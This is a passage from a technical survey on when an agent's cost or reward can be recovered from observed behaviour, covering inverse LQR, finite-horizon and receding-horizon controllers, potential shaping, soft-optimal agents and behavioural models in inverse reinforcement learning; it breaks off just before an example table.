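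Jean and Maslovskaya show that R remains ambiguous only when the problem has a product structure, meaning that some change of state and control coordinates splits the system into independent subsystems and the cost contains no products of controls from different subsystems. One can then multiply each subsystem's cost by a different positive number without changing any optimal trajectory. Their proof takes two matrices, R and R₂, that give the same trajectories, and shows that the eigenvalues of R⁻¹R₂ do not change over time and that directions with different eigenvalues evolve separately, which gives the product structure. There can be no more subsystems than controls, so a system with one control cannot split.

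For time-invariant systems, they also prove that uniqueness is generic, meaning that the unique cases contain an open and dense subset of all cases. An arbitrarily small change can therefore remove a product structure. But this result is about the set of all matrices, and engineers often build machines with separate axes on purpose. The three-axis vehicle has a product structure, so its control weights would stay ambiguous even with this richer data. A weak coupling between the axes would make R unique in principle, but the data would probably determine it poorly.

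Jean and Maslovskaya tested their reconstruction method on a system with three states and two controls. They sampled three trajectories at 20 points each, added noise of various sizes, and repeated the calculation 100 times at each noise level. The relative error stayed below 0.4, and at the highest noise level the optimisation succeeded in 90 of the 100 runs. They conclude that the method is stable, but the evidence is modest because they computed the error after averaging the estimates from all successful runs. A single noisy data set could give a much worse result.

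### Picking one cost from the set

For a fixed K, the relations between P, Q and R are linear, and the remaining conditions require certain matrices to be positive definite or semidefinite. Standard convex optimisation software can efficiently search the set of matrices that meet these conditions, even when it has many dimensions. Zhang and Ringh credit Boyd and colleagues (1994) with conditions of this kind in continuous time and Priess and colleagues (2014) with a discrete-time version.

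These matrix inequalities describe the whole set, so an extra criterion is needed to select one member. One possible criterion is to make the weights as even as possible by minimising the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q and R taken together. For the one-axis vehicle this selects μ = 0, the cost the example started from, where the ratio is 2. If the agent's true cost had been Q(5), its gain would have been the same and the criterion would still have selected μ = 0. The recovered cost then reflects the observer's preference for even weights, and more data on this policy could not correct it. Another natural criterion is the distance to a reference cost. An attacker also uses this criterion, with the true cost as the reference.

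These methods also need the gain K first. Zhang and Ringh object that estimating K separately ignores the fact that the data come from an optimal controller, so the estimate may not be optimal for any cost. For the three identical axes, even the slightest error that pushes the vehicle sideways, as the spiral controller described earlier does, gives the relevant matrix complex eigenvalues, and the inequalities have no solution. The observer then has to look for a cost whose optimal gain is close to the estimate.

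## What observed trajectories reveal about the cost

Most observers don't know the agent's gain and have to work from a set of runs, each a finite list of states and controls. These runs often reveal less about the cost than the complete policy would. But an agent working towards a fixed end time changes its gain as the end approaches. An observer who sees those changes can sometimes recover the state cost uniquely, whereas a steady infinite-horizon policy would be consistent with a whole family of state costs.

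### Why a finite horizon can restore uniqueness

A run passes through the states x_1, …, x_N, with a control at every state except the last. The cost is x_i'Qx_i + u_i'Ru_i at each step i from 1 to N − 1 and zero at the final state. The observer knows A, B and R. The matrix P_i of the future cost now depends on the step. P_N is zero, and the Riccati equation gives each earlier matrix from the one after it.

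Suppose that Q and Q + ΔQ lead to the same gain at every step, and let ΔP_i be the resulting change in P_i. As in the infinite-horizon case, equal gains require B'ΔP_i = 0, here at every step from 2 to N. The Riccati equation then reduces to

ΔP_i = ΔQ + A'ΔP_{i+1}A

Since ΔP_N = 0, ΔP_{N−1} equals ΔQ, and so ΔQ·B = 0. One step earlier, ΔP_{N−2} = ΔQ + A'ΔQA. Multiplying this by B leaves A'ΔQ·AB = 0, and because A is invertible, ΔQ·AB = 0. Continuing back gives ΔQ·A²B = 0 and so on. If the system is controllable, n such equations imply ΔQ = 0. Zhang and colleagues, who proved this for R equal to the identity, therefore require N ≥ n + 2.

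A potential term can now change which behaviour is optimal, because the run ends before the term fully cancels. The last step subtracts the potential at x_N from the cost, but the step that would add it back never happens. The agent's total cost therefore depends on the final state, which its controls affect.

The one-axis vehicle shows the effect. With an infinite horizon, agents with the stage costs p² + v² + 0.5u² and 1.5p² − 0.9pv + 0.955v² + 0.5u² follow the same policy. If both stop after a fixed number of steps, with no charge for the final state, their gains on position and velocity are:

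| Steps after the present one | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −0.168) | (0.080, −0.153) |
| 2 | (−0.016, −0.301) | (0.121, −0.263) |
| 4 | (−0.076, −0.490) | (0.124, −0.406) |
| 8 | (−0.231, −0.703) | (−0.026, −0.579) |
| 16 | (−0.441, −0.890) | (−0.354, −0.819) |
| 32 | (−0.527, −0.966) | (−0.523, −0.961) |
| no end | (−0.532, −0.970) | (−0.532, −0.970) |

Near the end, the second agent behaves like the first with an added reward of 5p² for its final position, so from rest it pushes the vehicle away from the target. With 32 steps to go, the two agents' gains differ by less than 1 per cent. The uniqueness result holds for any sufficiently long run, but nearly all the evidence lies in the last part of the run. An observer who misses the end, or does not know when it comes, can barely narrow the cost beyond the infinite-horizon family.

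### Which runs are enough

The observer sees states and controls and has to get from these to Q. For an optimal run with R equal to the identity, the controls satisfy

−u_{N−2} = B'Qx_{N−1}

−u_{N−3} = B'(Qx_{N−2} + A'Qx_{N−1})

and so on back to the first step. On the left is the marginal cost of a little more control, and on the right the marginal saving in later state costs. Once the states are known these equations are linear in Q, so with exact data the inverse problem is a matter of solving linear equations for a positive semidefinite matrix.

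A set of M runs gives M(N − 2)m equations for the n(n + 1)/2 entries of Q. If the coefficient matrix has full column rank, Q is unique. Zhang and colleagues point out that for a positive definite Q the rank condition is also necessary, because otherwise a small step in an undetermined direction gives another admissible cost. A Q that is only semidefinite can be unique even when the condition fails. In their example, with three states, one control and a single run of 15 steps, the equations do not determine Q in one direction, but every move in that direction makes the matrix indefinite.

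They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check, which is that n runs have linearly independent second-last states x_{N−1}. From these states, the first equation above determines B'Q, the second then determines B'A'Q, the third B'(A')²Q, and controllability yields Q. With exact data, n independent starting states are enough, since A + BK_i is invertible at every step and so keeps independent states independent. Noisy data makes this harder, because a good controller has brought the state close to zero by the second-last step, and the observer has to measure these small states accurately.

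### Estimating the cost from noisy runs

A simple way to estimate Q from noisy data is to insert the measured states into the optimality equations and choose the Q that violates them least. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of estimate need not converge to the true cost, however many runs the observer collects. The measured states multiply Q in the equations, so their errors do not simply average out.

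Zhang and colleagues instead compute, for each candidate Q, the optimal run from each recorded starting state, and choose the Q whose runs lie closest to the measurements in squared distance. They prove that this estimate converges in probability to the true Q as the number of runs grows. For this to hold, the noise must have zero mean and finite variance, the starting states must be independent of the noise and cover every direction from the origin, and the observer must know a bound on the size of Q. In simulations with 200 random two-state systems, each with 200 runs of 50 steps, the method did better than an established method of the simpler kind.

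The guarantee applies to the global minimum of a nonconvex problem, but a numerical solver may stop at a local one. Zhang and Ringh's *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* avoids this by formulating the estimation as a convex problem. For any candidate cost, the present stage cost plus the expected future cost is at least V(x), with equality only if the observed control is optimal for that candidate. The estimator minimises the average gap between this sum and V(x). It remains consistent under both system disturbances and measurement noise, but the observer must know the covariances of both in advance.

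Zhang and Ringh also widen the class of costs. Q may be indefinite, as long as the control problem still has a solution, and the cost may include a linear term q'x. The uniqueness argument survives both changes. It never used the sign of Q, and for a change Δq in the linear term it gives B'Δq = 0, B'A'Δq = 0 and so on, which again forces Δq to be zero. The runs may have different lengths, provided that the longest possible length occurs with positive probability and is at least n + 1. (One step fewer is enough here because the agent also pays the ordinary state cost at the final state.)

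### An unknown control weight or final cost

So far the observer has known R and the cost of the final state. Cao, Li and colleagues examine what happens without this knowledge, in continuous time and with the gain K(t) known over the whole interval. Let the agent pay x'Fx for its final state. If the observer knows Q and F but not R, the matrix P(t) follows from

−dP/dt = A'P + P(A + BK) + Q

starting from P = F at the end and working backwards. R does not appear, because its whole effect on P comes through the observed gain. The relation B'P = −RK then gives linear equations for R. They have a single solution exactly when the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the interval, which means that no fixed combination of the controls is zero throughout. If the agent never uses some combination, its price stays unknown. When K has full rank at even one moment, that moment is enough.

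Knowing F alone can also be enough. At the end of the interval P equals F, so the last gain determines R if F is positive definite and no control is redundant. For dx/dt = u, for example, the last gain is −F/R. Knowing F also fixes the scale of R, which behaviour alone cannot determine.

Cao, Li and colleagues show that if R and F are known and the true Q is positive definite, Q is unique if and only if the system is controllable. An uncontrollable system has motions that no control can influence, so the cost of these motions does not affect the agent's behaviour. They also show that if R and Q are known instead, controllability guarantees a unique F.

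The situation is worse when Q and F are both unknown. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, show that with fewer controls than states the potential terms return. For any symmetric S with SB = 0, the pair

Q + τ(A'S + SA),  F − τS

gives the same gain at every moment as Q and F, and if Q is positive definite, some of these pairs are always admissible. The final cost absorbs the refund that previously gave the potential term away. In the vehicle example, the second agent's gains would agree with the first agent's at every step if it also paid 5p² for its final position. A finite horizon therefore restores uniqueness only for an observer who already knows something about the final cost.

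### Unknown dynamics and sensitivity to noise

Yu and colleagues remove the new ambiguity by assuming that F is a known multiple of Q, and fix the scale by requiring the diagonal entries of R to sum to m. They then drop the assumption that the observer knows A and B, and recover the cost from the runs in three stages.

The first stage recovers the gain K(t). If the starting states span the state space, the states and controls at time t determine K(t), and how the states move determines the closed-loop matrix A + BK(t).

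The second stage separates A from B. A steady gain makes this impossible. If K is constant, the observer can change B arbitrarily and adjust A so that A + BK stays the same. With a varying gain, the observer can subtract the time averages from both sides, which removes A:

(A + BK(t)) − average = B(K(t) − average of K)

This determines B if the gain varies in every direction of the control space. With a single control, any variation in the gain is enough. But if some combination of several controls has a constant gain, part of B remains undetermined, even if some of the gains change.

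Finally, with A, B and K(t) known, the optimality conditions are linear in Q and R, and the observer solves them for the cost. The normalised cost is unique if no nonzero change to Q and R, within the assumed class, satisfies these conditions. If Q is positive definite, the converse also holds.

Yu and colleagues define a number for each stage. The first is the smallest eigenvalue, over the whole interval, of the matrix X(t)X(t)' built from the states of all runs. The second is the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for the variation in the gain. The third is the smallest violation of the optimality conditions that a unit-size change in Q and R can cause. If all three are positive, then A, B and the normalised cost are identifiable.

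These numbers also separate two problems that look alike in practice. When the third number is zero and Q is positive definite, different costs produce exactly the same runs, so more or better data of this kind cannot distinguish them. When it is positive but small, the cost is unique, but quite different costs produce nearly the same runs. Better sensors or more repetitions then help, although the observer may need a great many repetitions. The error bounds of Yu and colleagues grow rapidly as any of the numbers approaches zero, and errors in the gain lead to errors in A and B, which lead to errors in the cost.

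The vehicle with many steps to go falls into the second group, since its gains barely change and hardly differ between the two agents. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from data. Noise alone will usually make an estimated gain vary a little, so an estimated variation slightly above zero is weak evidence that the true gain varies. The observer has to compare the estimate with the variation that noise would produce by itself.

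### Controllers that replan at every step

Many controllers plan over a finite horizon but never reach its end. A receding-horizon controller computes an optimal plan for the next T steps, carries out only the first control, and then makes a new plan of the same length from the new state. The observer never sees the later controls in each plan, where the gain would change. Since every plan has the same length, the controller applies the same gain K and offset k at every step, so the observer doesn't get the variation that the previous results depended on.

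For this setting, Jin and colleagues derive two upper limits on the number of cost parameters an observer can identify. The first is m times the number of observations, since each observation supplies m numbers. The second is m(n + 1), the number of entries in K and k, however long the record. If the cost has no linear terms, the offset k is zero and the second limit falls to mn. Staying within both limits is necessary for identifying the parameters, but not sufficient. To determine whether they can be identified in a particular case, one has to check whether only one cost allows each observed first control to be completed to an optimal plan.

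Linear terms in the cost are especially hard to recover. If Q and R are known, one exact observation determines the offset in the control law, and later observations add nothing. But the offset has only m entries and q has n, so q stays ambiguous when there are fewer controls than states, although a complete finite-horizon run would determine it.

More generally, an exact observation is redundant if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is a plane. Two policies of the form Kx + k that agree at some points also agree on the whole affine hull of those points, so a new state inside the hull cannot rule out any cost consistent with the earlier observations. For a system with n state variables, at most n + 1 well-chosen observations provide all the available information, and n are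 enough if the cost has no linear terms. An observer who can choose which states to observe should choose ones outside the current hull.

The same fact makes it easier to predict the control than to recover the cost. Every cost that fits the observations predicts the right control at every state in the hull, including states the controller has never visited. Outside the hull, Jin and colleagues bound the error by the distance from the hull times the size of the difference between the inferred gain and the true one. The observer does not know the true gain, so this bound is more useful for understanding how errors grow than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular prediction.

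Jin and colleagues tested these ideas on a system with two states and one control:

A = [ 1  0.2 ; 0  1 ],  B = [ 0.02 ; 0.2 ],  Q = [ 2  0.25 ; 0.25  0.8 ],  R = 0.05

The controller planned ten steps ahead, and the observer knew everything except Q. From eight consecutive observations, starting at (2, −0.5), they estimated Q and used it to predict the first control at 1,000 new states for a controller that plans only four or two steps ahead. They compared this with two other methods. Policy fitting estimates the gain by regression and keeps it when the horizon changes. Finite-horizon inverse LQR treats the eight observations as one eight-step plan. The mean absolute errors were:

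| Method | Exact data, horizon 4 | Exact data, horizon 2 | Noisy data, horizon 4 | Noisy data, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding-horizon inverse LQR | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Finite-horizon inverse LQR | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Policy fitting | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

In the noisy case, each recorded control had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the typical control. An inferred cost clearly transfers better to a new horizon than a fitted gain, which cannot respond to the change. The advantage of modelling the replanning correctly is less certain. With noisy data, it was small at horizon 4, and finite-horizon inverse LQR did marginally better at horizon 2. All of these figures come from one run on one system.

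The experiment also illustrates the limits on recovery. Q has three unknown entries, but with n = 2, m = 1 and no linear terms the limit is mn = 2, so the data cannot determine Q. Even with exact data, the estimate differed from the true matrix by 0.24 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), about 11 per cent of the size of Q. At the original horizon, every cost that fits the data gives the right control everywhere, because the observed states span the plane. The errors at shorter horizons with exact data therefore come from choosing a wrong cost among those that fit.

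A short calculation suggests which part of Q was wrong. Write p and v for the two states. The combination p − 0.1v becomes p + 0.1v one step later, whatever the control, so

pv = 2.5 · [ (next value of p − 0.1v)² − (present value of p − 0.1v)² ]

and any multiple of pv is a potential term. With an infinite horizon, the off-diagonal entry of Q could take any value that keeps Q positive semidefinite without changing the gain. Ten steps are long enough here for the first gain to be close to its infinite-horizon value, so the undetermined direction should be nearly the same. At a horizon of two steps, the product pv has a substantial effect on the control, and an error in its weight becomes visible. The slightly smaller errors with noisy data are then no surprise. The noise can move the estimate along this direction, sometimes towards the true cost.

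### Costs built from features and limits on the control

Outside the quadratic class, researchers usually write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as energy use or distance from a partner, and try to recover the weights. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, analyse such costs for linear systems in continuous time. The features are smooth convex functions of the state trajectory, and their weights are nonnegative. The control has a quadratic cost with a known coefficient, and each control input must stay between fixed bounds.

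The known control cost fixes the scale and ensures that each set of weights has exactly one optimal run. The run changes continuously with the weights, and Yu and Wang give an explicit limit on how fast. The change isn't always smooth, because a small shift in a weight can make a control reach or leave one of its bounds.

Their condition for identifiability requires that the optimal run depend smoothly on the weights near their true values, and that every small change in the weights alter the observed part of the run to first order. If both hold, no other weights in some neighbourhood of the true ones produce the same observed run. One can check the second requirement by computing the derivative of the observed run with respect to each weight and testing whether the matrix of inner products of these derivatives is positive definite. If the observer sees only the states, the test uses only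 the derivatives of the states. The result is local, so quite different weights might still explain the same run.

For noisy data, Yu and Wang assume that the mismatch between the predicted and true trajectories is at least a constant times the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. If measurement errors have size δ, an estimate near the true weights is then off by at most Cδ, where C is inversely proportional to that constant. The argument does not require the trajectory to vary smoothly with the weights, so it also covers points where a control is just reaching its bound.

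A small example shows both kinds of difficulty. Let dx/dt = u for one unit of time, with u between −1 and 1, and let the cost be w times the squared final state plus half the integral of u². From a starting state x₀ between 0 and 1, the best control is constant and equal to

u = −2wx₀/(1 + 2w)

From x₀ = 10, the same formula holds only while the control it gives stays within the bounds. For every w of at least 1/18, the control is −1 throughout, so an observer who sees this run learns only that w is at least 1/18, however many times the run is repeated. From x₀ = 1, the control never reaches the bound, and w is identifiable. But weights of 50 and 100 give controls of −0.990 and −0.995, so a measurement error of 1 per cent is enough to hide the difference in a single run. Repeating the run helps in this case because the errors average out.

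## Rewards in discrete decision problems and inverse reinforcement learning

An observed gain gives equations for the weights of a quadratic cost. If an agent always takes the best of finitely many actions, its choices give only inequalities for its reward, and many more rewards satisfy these than would satisfy equations. Agents that choose partly at random reveal more about their reward, because the probabilities of their actions vary smoothly with it.

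### Inequalities for a deterministic policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They started with rewards r(s) that depend only on the state. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and T_π the matrix when it follows the policy π. The values of the states under π are then

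V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹r

The policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays. In every state, the action it prescribes must lead to an expected next value at least as high as any other action would. Substituting the formula for V turns this requirement into

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every action a

With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in r. The same reasoning works for rewards r(s,a), but the values then come from the rewards of the prescribed actions, and the inequalities compare r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] across actions.

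If a reward satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two such rewards. The solutions therefore form a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward. If some reward satisfies every inequality strictly, it still satisfies them all after any sufficiently small change, so the cone has a nonempty interior.

A system with two states shows how much rewards can vary and still explain the same behaviour. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state, and γ = 0.9. If the agent always stays, a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving explains its behaviour, since always staying is worth 10 and moving once and then staying is worth 9. All four rewards can change independently by up to 0.05 without making a move worthwhile. By contrast, the quadratic costs that share a gain form a set with fewer dimensions than the space of weights, so most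 small changes to the weights change the gain.

If the reward depends only on the state, some policies are optimal only when the reward is constant. With two states, "always stay" is one such policy. Staying in state 1 requires V(1) ≥ V(2) and staying in state 2 requires the reverse, so the two values, and therefore the two rewards, must be equal. Going to state 1 and remaining there is optimal whenever r(1) ≥ r(2), which holds for half of all state rewards. As with quadratic costs, the class of rewards determines which policies have an informative explanation.

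Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify these problems by treating the coefficients of each inequality as a point and asking whether all the points can lie on one side of a plane through the origin. If the points surround the origin, they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal. This can't be right as stated, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The coefficients of each inequality sum to zero, so the points all lie in one plane and never surround the origin in the full space. The classification works if one ignores constant rewards and checks whether the points surround the origin within that plane.

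The width of the cone matters when the observer must estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio measure it by the largest margin with which a reward of unit size can satisfy all the inequalities. They then choose the smallest reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities with a fixed margin. If the errors in the coefficients are at most half the width, this reward also makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows roughly as n² log(nk) divided by the squared width. If the cone has no interior, no finite number of samples suffices, because an arbitrarily small estimation error can remove all the informative solutions.

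Choosing one reward from the cone requires an extra criterion, as it did for quadratic costs. Ng and Russell's linear programme favours rewards that make the policy's action in each state much more valuable than the next-best action, and it penalises large rewards. The policy is optimal under the chosen reward, but the criterion determines the size of these gaps in value, because the agent's choices contain no information about how large they are.

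### Potential shaping

Engineers often add rewards to help a learner, for example by paying a robot for each step towards its goal. If steps away from the goal cost nothing, the robot can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such accidents. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

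γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for a transition from s to s'.

This is the same potential term as in the linear-quadratic case. With Φ(x) = x'Mx and the sign reversed to turn reward into cost, the added term is x'Mx − γx_next'Mx_next. It leaves the ranking of policies unchanged for the same reason. The two cases differ in how many potentials they allow. A reward r(s,a) can be any table of numbers, so every Φ is allowed, which gives one free number per state. If A is invertible, the quadratic class allows only potentials with MB = 0. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state imposes a similar restriction, because the expected next potential must then be the same for every action.

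Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than positive scaling or adding a potential term can alter the optimal policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where certain facts about the dynamics are known. It also describes other researchers' generalisations, in which the potential depends on the action or the time step.

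The converse concerns reward changes that must preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In one known environment, many other changes also preserve it, and the cone contains all of them. In the earlier example of one state with two actions worth 1 and 0.9, lowering the second reward to 0.1 is not a potential term, but the agent still takes the first action.

### Agents that choose at random

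Now suppose the agent in this example chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. It takes the better action 52.5 per cent of the time when the values are 1 and 0.9, and 71 per cent of the time when they are 1 and 0.1. An observer with enough data can infer the difference between the two values from how often the agent takes each action.

One way to obtain such behaviour is to give the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step it receives r(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of π(·|s), where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and λ is the temperature. The policy that maximises the discounted sum is called entropy-regularised or soft-optimal. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] be the value of taking action a and continuing optimally. The solution is

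V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly, and as λ approaches zero it always takes the best action.

Taking logarithms in the second equation and inserting the definition of Q gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that nothing in the policy restricts V. For any function v of the state, the reward

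r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

makes π soft-optimal and has v as its optimal value. To check this, add γE[v(s')] to the reward, divide by λ and sum the exponentials over actions. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the result is exp(v(s)/λ), so v satisfies the equation for V. Discounting ensures that this equation has only one solution.

The rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy are therefore λ log π plus any potential term. A count of dimensions confirms this, since the reward table has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, leaving n free numbers, one of which is an overall constant. The assumption about how the agent randomises thus reduces the set of possible rewards from an nk-dimensional cone to an n-dimensional flat set.

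Cao and colleagues illustrate the remaining ambiguity with a random system of 10 states and 5 actions. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six random starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy to within about 10⁻⁴ but did not match the true reward, and because the inputs were exact, a lack of data could not explain the mismatch.

### Two rewards behind one policy

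The two-state system is small enough to show what the free numbers mean. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose that the agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.5. Setting v to zero in both states gives one possible reward. Setting v(1) = 0 and v(2) = −2 gives another:

| State and action | Probability | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
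| State 1, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| State 1, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.19 |
| State 2, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.89 |
| State 2, move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.69 |

An agent with the rewards in the third column usually stays in state 1 because moving is unpleasant in itself. An agent with the rewards in the last column would get a higher immediate reward for moving out of state 1, but it usually stays because moving would put it in state 2, where it loses 0.89 for every further step and 2.69 when it leaves.

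If both agents stopped caring about the future, the first would still leave state 1 with probability 0.2, while the second would leave with probability 0.6. So although their choices in the original problem cannot distinguish them, their behaviour under another discount factor or in another environment can help to do so.

### The same model in economics

Economists derived these probabilities differently. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action carries a bonus or penalty at every step that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent always takes the action with the highest total value, including this bonus or penalty, so its choices look random only to the observer. A labour economist might use such a model to infer what workers value from the jobs they accept.

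If the private terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities have the same exponential form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide when the Gumbel terms have mean zero and unit scale and the temperature is 1. The same reward then gives the same policy and distribution of trajectories, so an observer cannot tell from states and actions alone whether an agent randomises or responds to unseen circumstances.

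Kang credits the classical identification result for these models to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), nearly two decades before the theorem of Cao and colleagues. It makes the reward unique by assuming that the observer already knows the reward of one anchor action in every state. At unit temperature, if a₀ is the anchor, the reward formula becomes

v(s) − γE[v(s') | s, a₀] = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s)

These are n linear equations for the n free numbers, and discounting guarantees a single solution.

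The inferred reward can depend heavily on the anchor. In the two-state system, if the observer assumes a reward of 0 for staying in either state, the inferred reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 is −5.6. If the observer instead assumes a reward of −1 for staying in state 2, the inferred reward becomes 3.4. The agent could stay in state 2 indefinitely, so an error of 1 per step in the anchor changes the value of that state by 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the inferred reward for moving there by 9. Economists sometimes have a natural anchor, such as the option of buying nothing, but they still need to know its reward in every state.

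### What the spread of the controls reveals

Randomness also helps in the linear-quadratic case. By the completed square found earlier, the total expected cost of applying u in state x and continuing optimally exceeds the minimum by

(u − Kx)'W(u − Kx), with W = R + γB'PB

A soft-optimal controller chooses u with a density proportional to the exponential of minus this excess divided by λ. Its controls therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with mean Kx and covariance

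(λ/2)(R + γB'PB)⁻¹

The spread does not depend on the state, so the entropy bonus only adds a constant to the future cost and leaves P and K the same as for the ordinary controller.

In the scalar example with both weights equal to 1, W is 2.618, and at λ = 1 the controls have a variance of 0.191. Doubling both weights leaves the gain at −0.618 but halves the variance to 0.095, because an agent with more at stake deviates less from its best control. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore recover the scale of the weights from the variance, which is not possible from the gain alone.

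With several controls, the covariance reveals more than the scale. If A is invertible, the gain formula gives γB'P = −WKA⁻¹, and substituting this into the definition of W yields

R = W(I + KA⁻¹B)

Everything on the right-hand side is now known, so the observer recovers all of R, including the relative weights of the controls. For the three-axis vehicle, this removes the 6 dimensions of ambiguity that came from the unknown matrix S. The other 6, which come from potential terms in the positions, remain because they change neither W nor K.

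If the temperature is unknown, the observer learns only W/λ. This ratio fixes the relative weights of the controls, but doubling both the cost and the temperature does not change the observed behaviour. Measurement error adds to the observed variance, so an observer who attributes all of the variance to the agent will underestimate the scale of the cost.

Cao and colleagues solve the scalar case for the wider class that allows products of x and u, with noise that may grow with the state or the control. The remaining ambiguity then consists of the three coefficients of a quadratic potential. (Their solution contains a sign error. In the coefficient of x, the linear part of the potential should be multiplied by γA − 1, where they print γA + 1.)

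### General state and action spaces

Cao and colleagues proved their main theorem for finite sets and expected it to carry over to continuous ones with some technical care. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to Borel spaces, a very broad class that includes the usual spaces of positions, speeds and forces. They work with a finite horizon and let the reward change over time. In their setting the relation between policy and value rearranges to

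r_t(s,a) = λ log p_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − E[v_{t+1}(s')]

where p_t is a probability density and v_t is zero after the last step. One free number per state becomes one free function of the state for each time step.

On a continuous action space, entropy and density depend on the measure used for the actions. For example, a uniform distribution over forces is not uniform over their squares. The observer has to know which measure the agent's entropy bonus uses, because assuming a different one changes the inferred reward by a function of the action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also require bounded rewards and a finite measure on the actions. The linear-quadratic regulator has unbounded costs and controls, so it satisfies neither condition and still needs its own calculation.

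Their analysis also shows that if the observer puts no restriction on the reward, every v_t can be set to zero, which leaves r_t = λ log p_t. Fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. Inverse reinforcement learning adds information only if the class of rewards excludes some of the alternatives.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed trajectories. Error in each direction is counted according to how sharply the fit worsens along it. Changing the weights in a way that only adds a potential term does not worsen the fit, so errors in that direction are not counted. The estimated reward can therefore be far from the true one even when the measured error falls at this fast rate.

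### Changes that a model of behaviour cannot detect

Every result so far assumes some rule that determines the agent's policy from its reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start from this rule, which they call a behavioural model. The model assigns a policy to each reward, so rewards can be grouped by the policy they share. No algorithm that relies on the model can distinguish the rewards within a group, however much data it has.

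They analyse the three models that most algorithms use. Two of them are the optimal agent and the soft-optimal agent. The third is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which also chooses with exponential probabilities but computes the value of each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. It makes mistakes without planning for them. At unit temperature its rewards have the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log(max π(·|s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

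where max π(·|s) is the probability of the most likely action in state s. A potential term is again undetectable, so the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models are blind to the same changes. Yet they can draw different conclusions from the same policy. For the two-state policy in the table, no reward fits both models, because the extra term differs between the states and no potential can absorb it. (What follows from assuming the wrong model is a separate question.)

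Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which reveals a further ambiguity. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a sure payment of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Any change in r(s,a,s') that averages to zero over the next states is therefore undetectable from the agent's behaviour, but it begins to matter when the transition probabilities change.

Ambiguity in the reward is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same result in the observer's intended use. Skalse and Abate find that this holds for all three models when the observer uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but that it can fail in a new one. Even in the original environment, some models are more informative than others. Potential terms preserve the ranking of all policies, so a soft-optimal agent also reveals which of two bad policies is worse, while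 an optimal agent reveals only which policy is best.

### Agents that discount the near future more steeply

All three models assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate point to extensive behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. For such agents, the ambiguity can do harm even in the original environment. The following original calculation uses a simple version of this behaviour.

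Suppose the agent gives the present reward full weight and a reward i steps ahead the weight bγ^i, with b below 1. It knows it will choose the same way later. Let U(s) be the ordinary discounted value, with b = 1, of the rewards it will actually collect from state s onwards. At each step it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of r(s,a) + bγE[U(s')].

As before, the policy does not restrict U, so there is one free number per state. But changing U by a function φ now changes the reward by

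φ(s) − γE[φ(s') | s, a] + (1 − b)γ(E[φ(s') | s, a] − E_π[φ(s') | s])

where E_π averages over the agent's own choice of action. The first two terms are a potential term. The rest depends on the action and vanishes only when b = 1 or when all actions lead to the same expected φ. It can change which policy is best in the long run.

Take the two-state policy again, with γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Both of the following rewards produce exactly the same choice probabilities:

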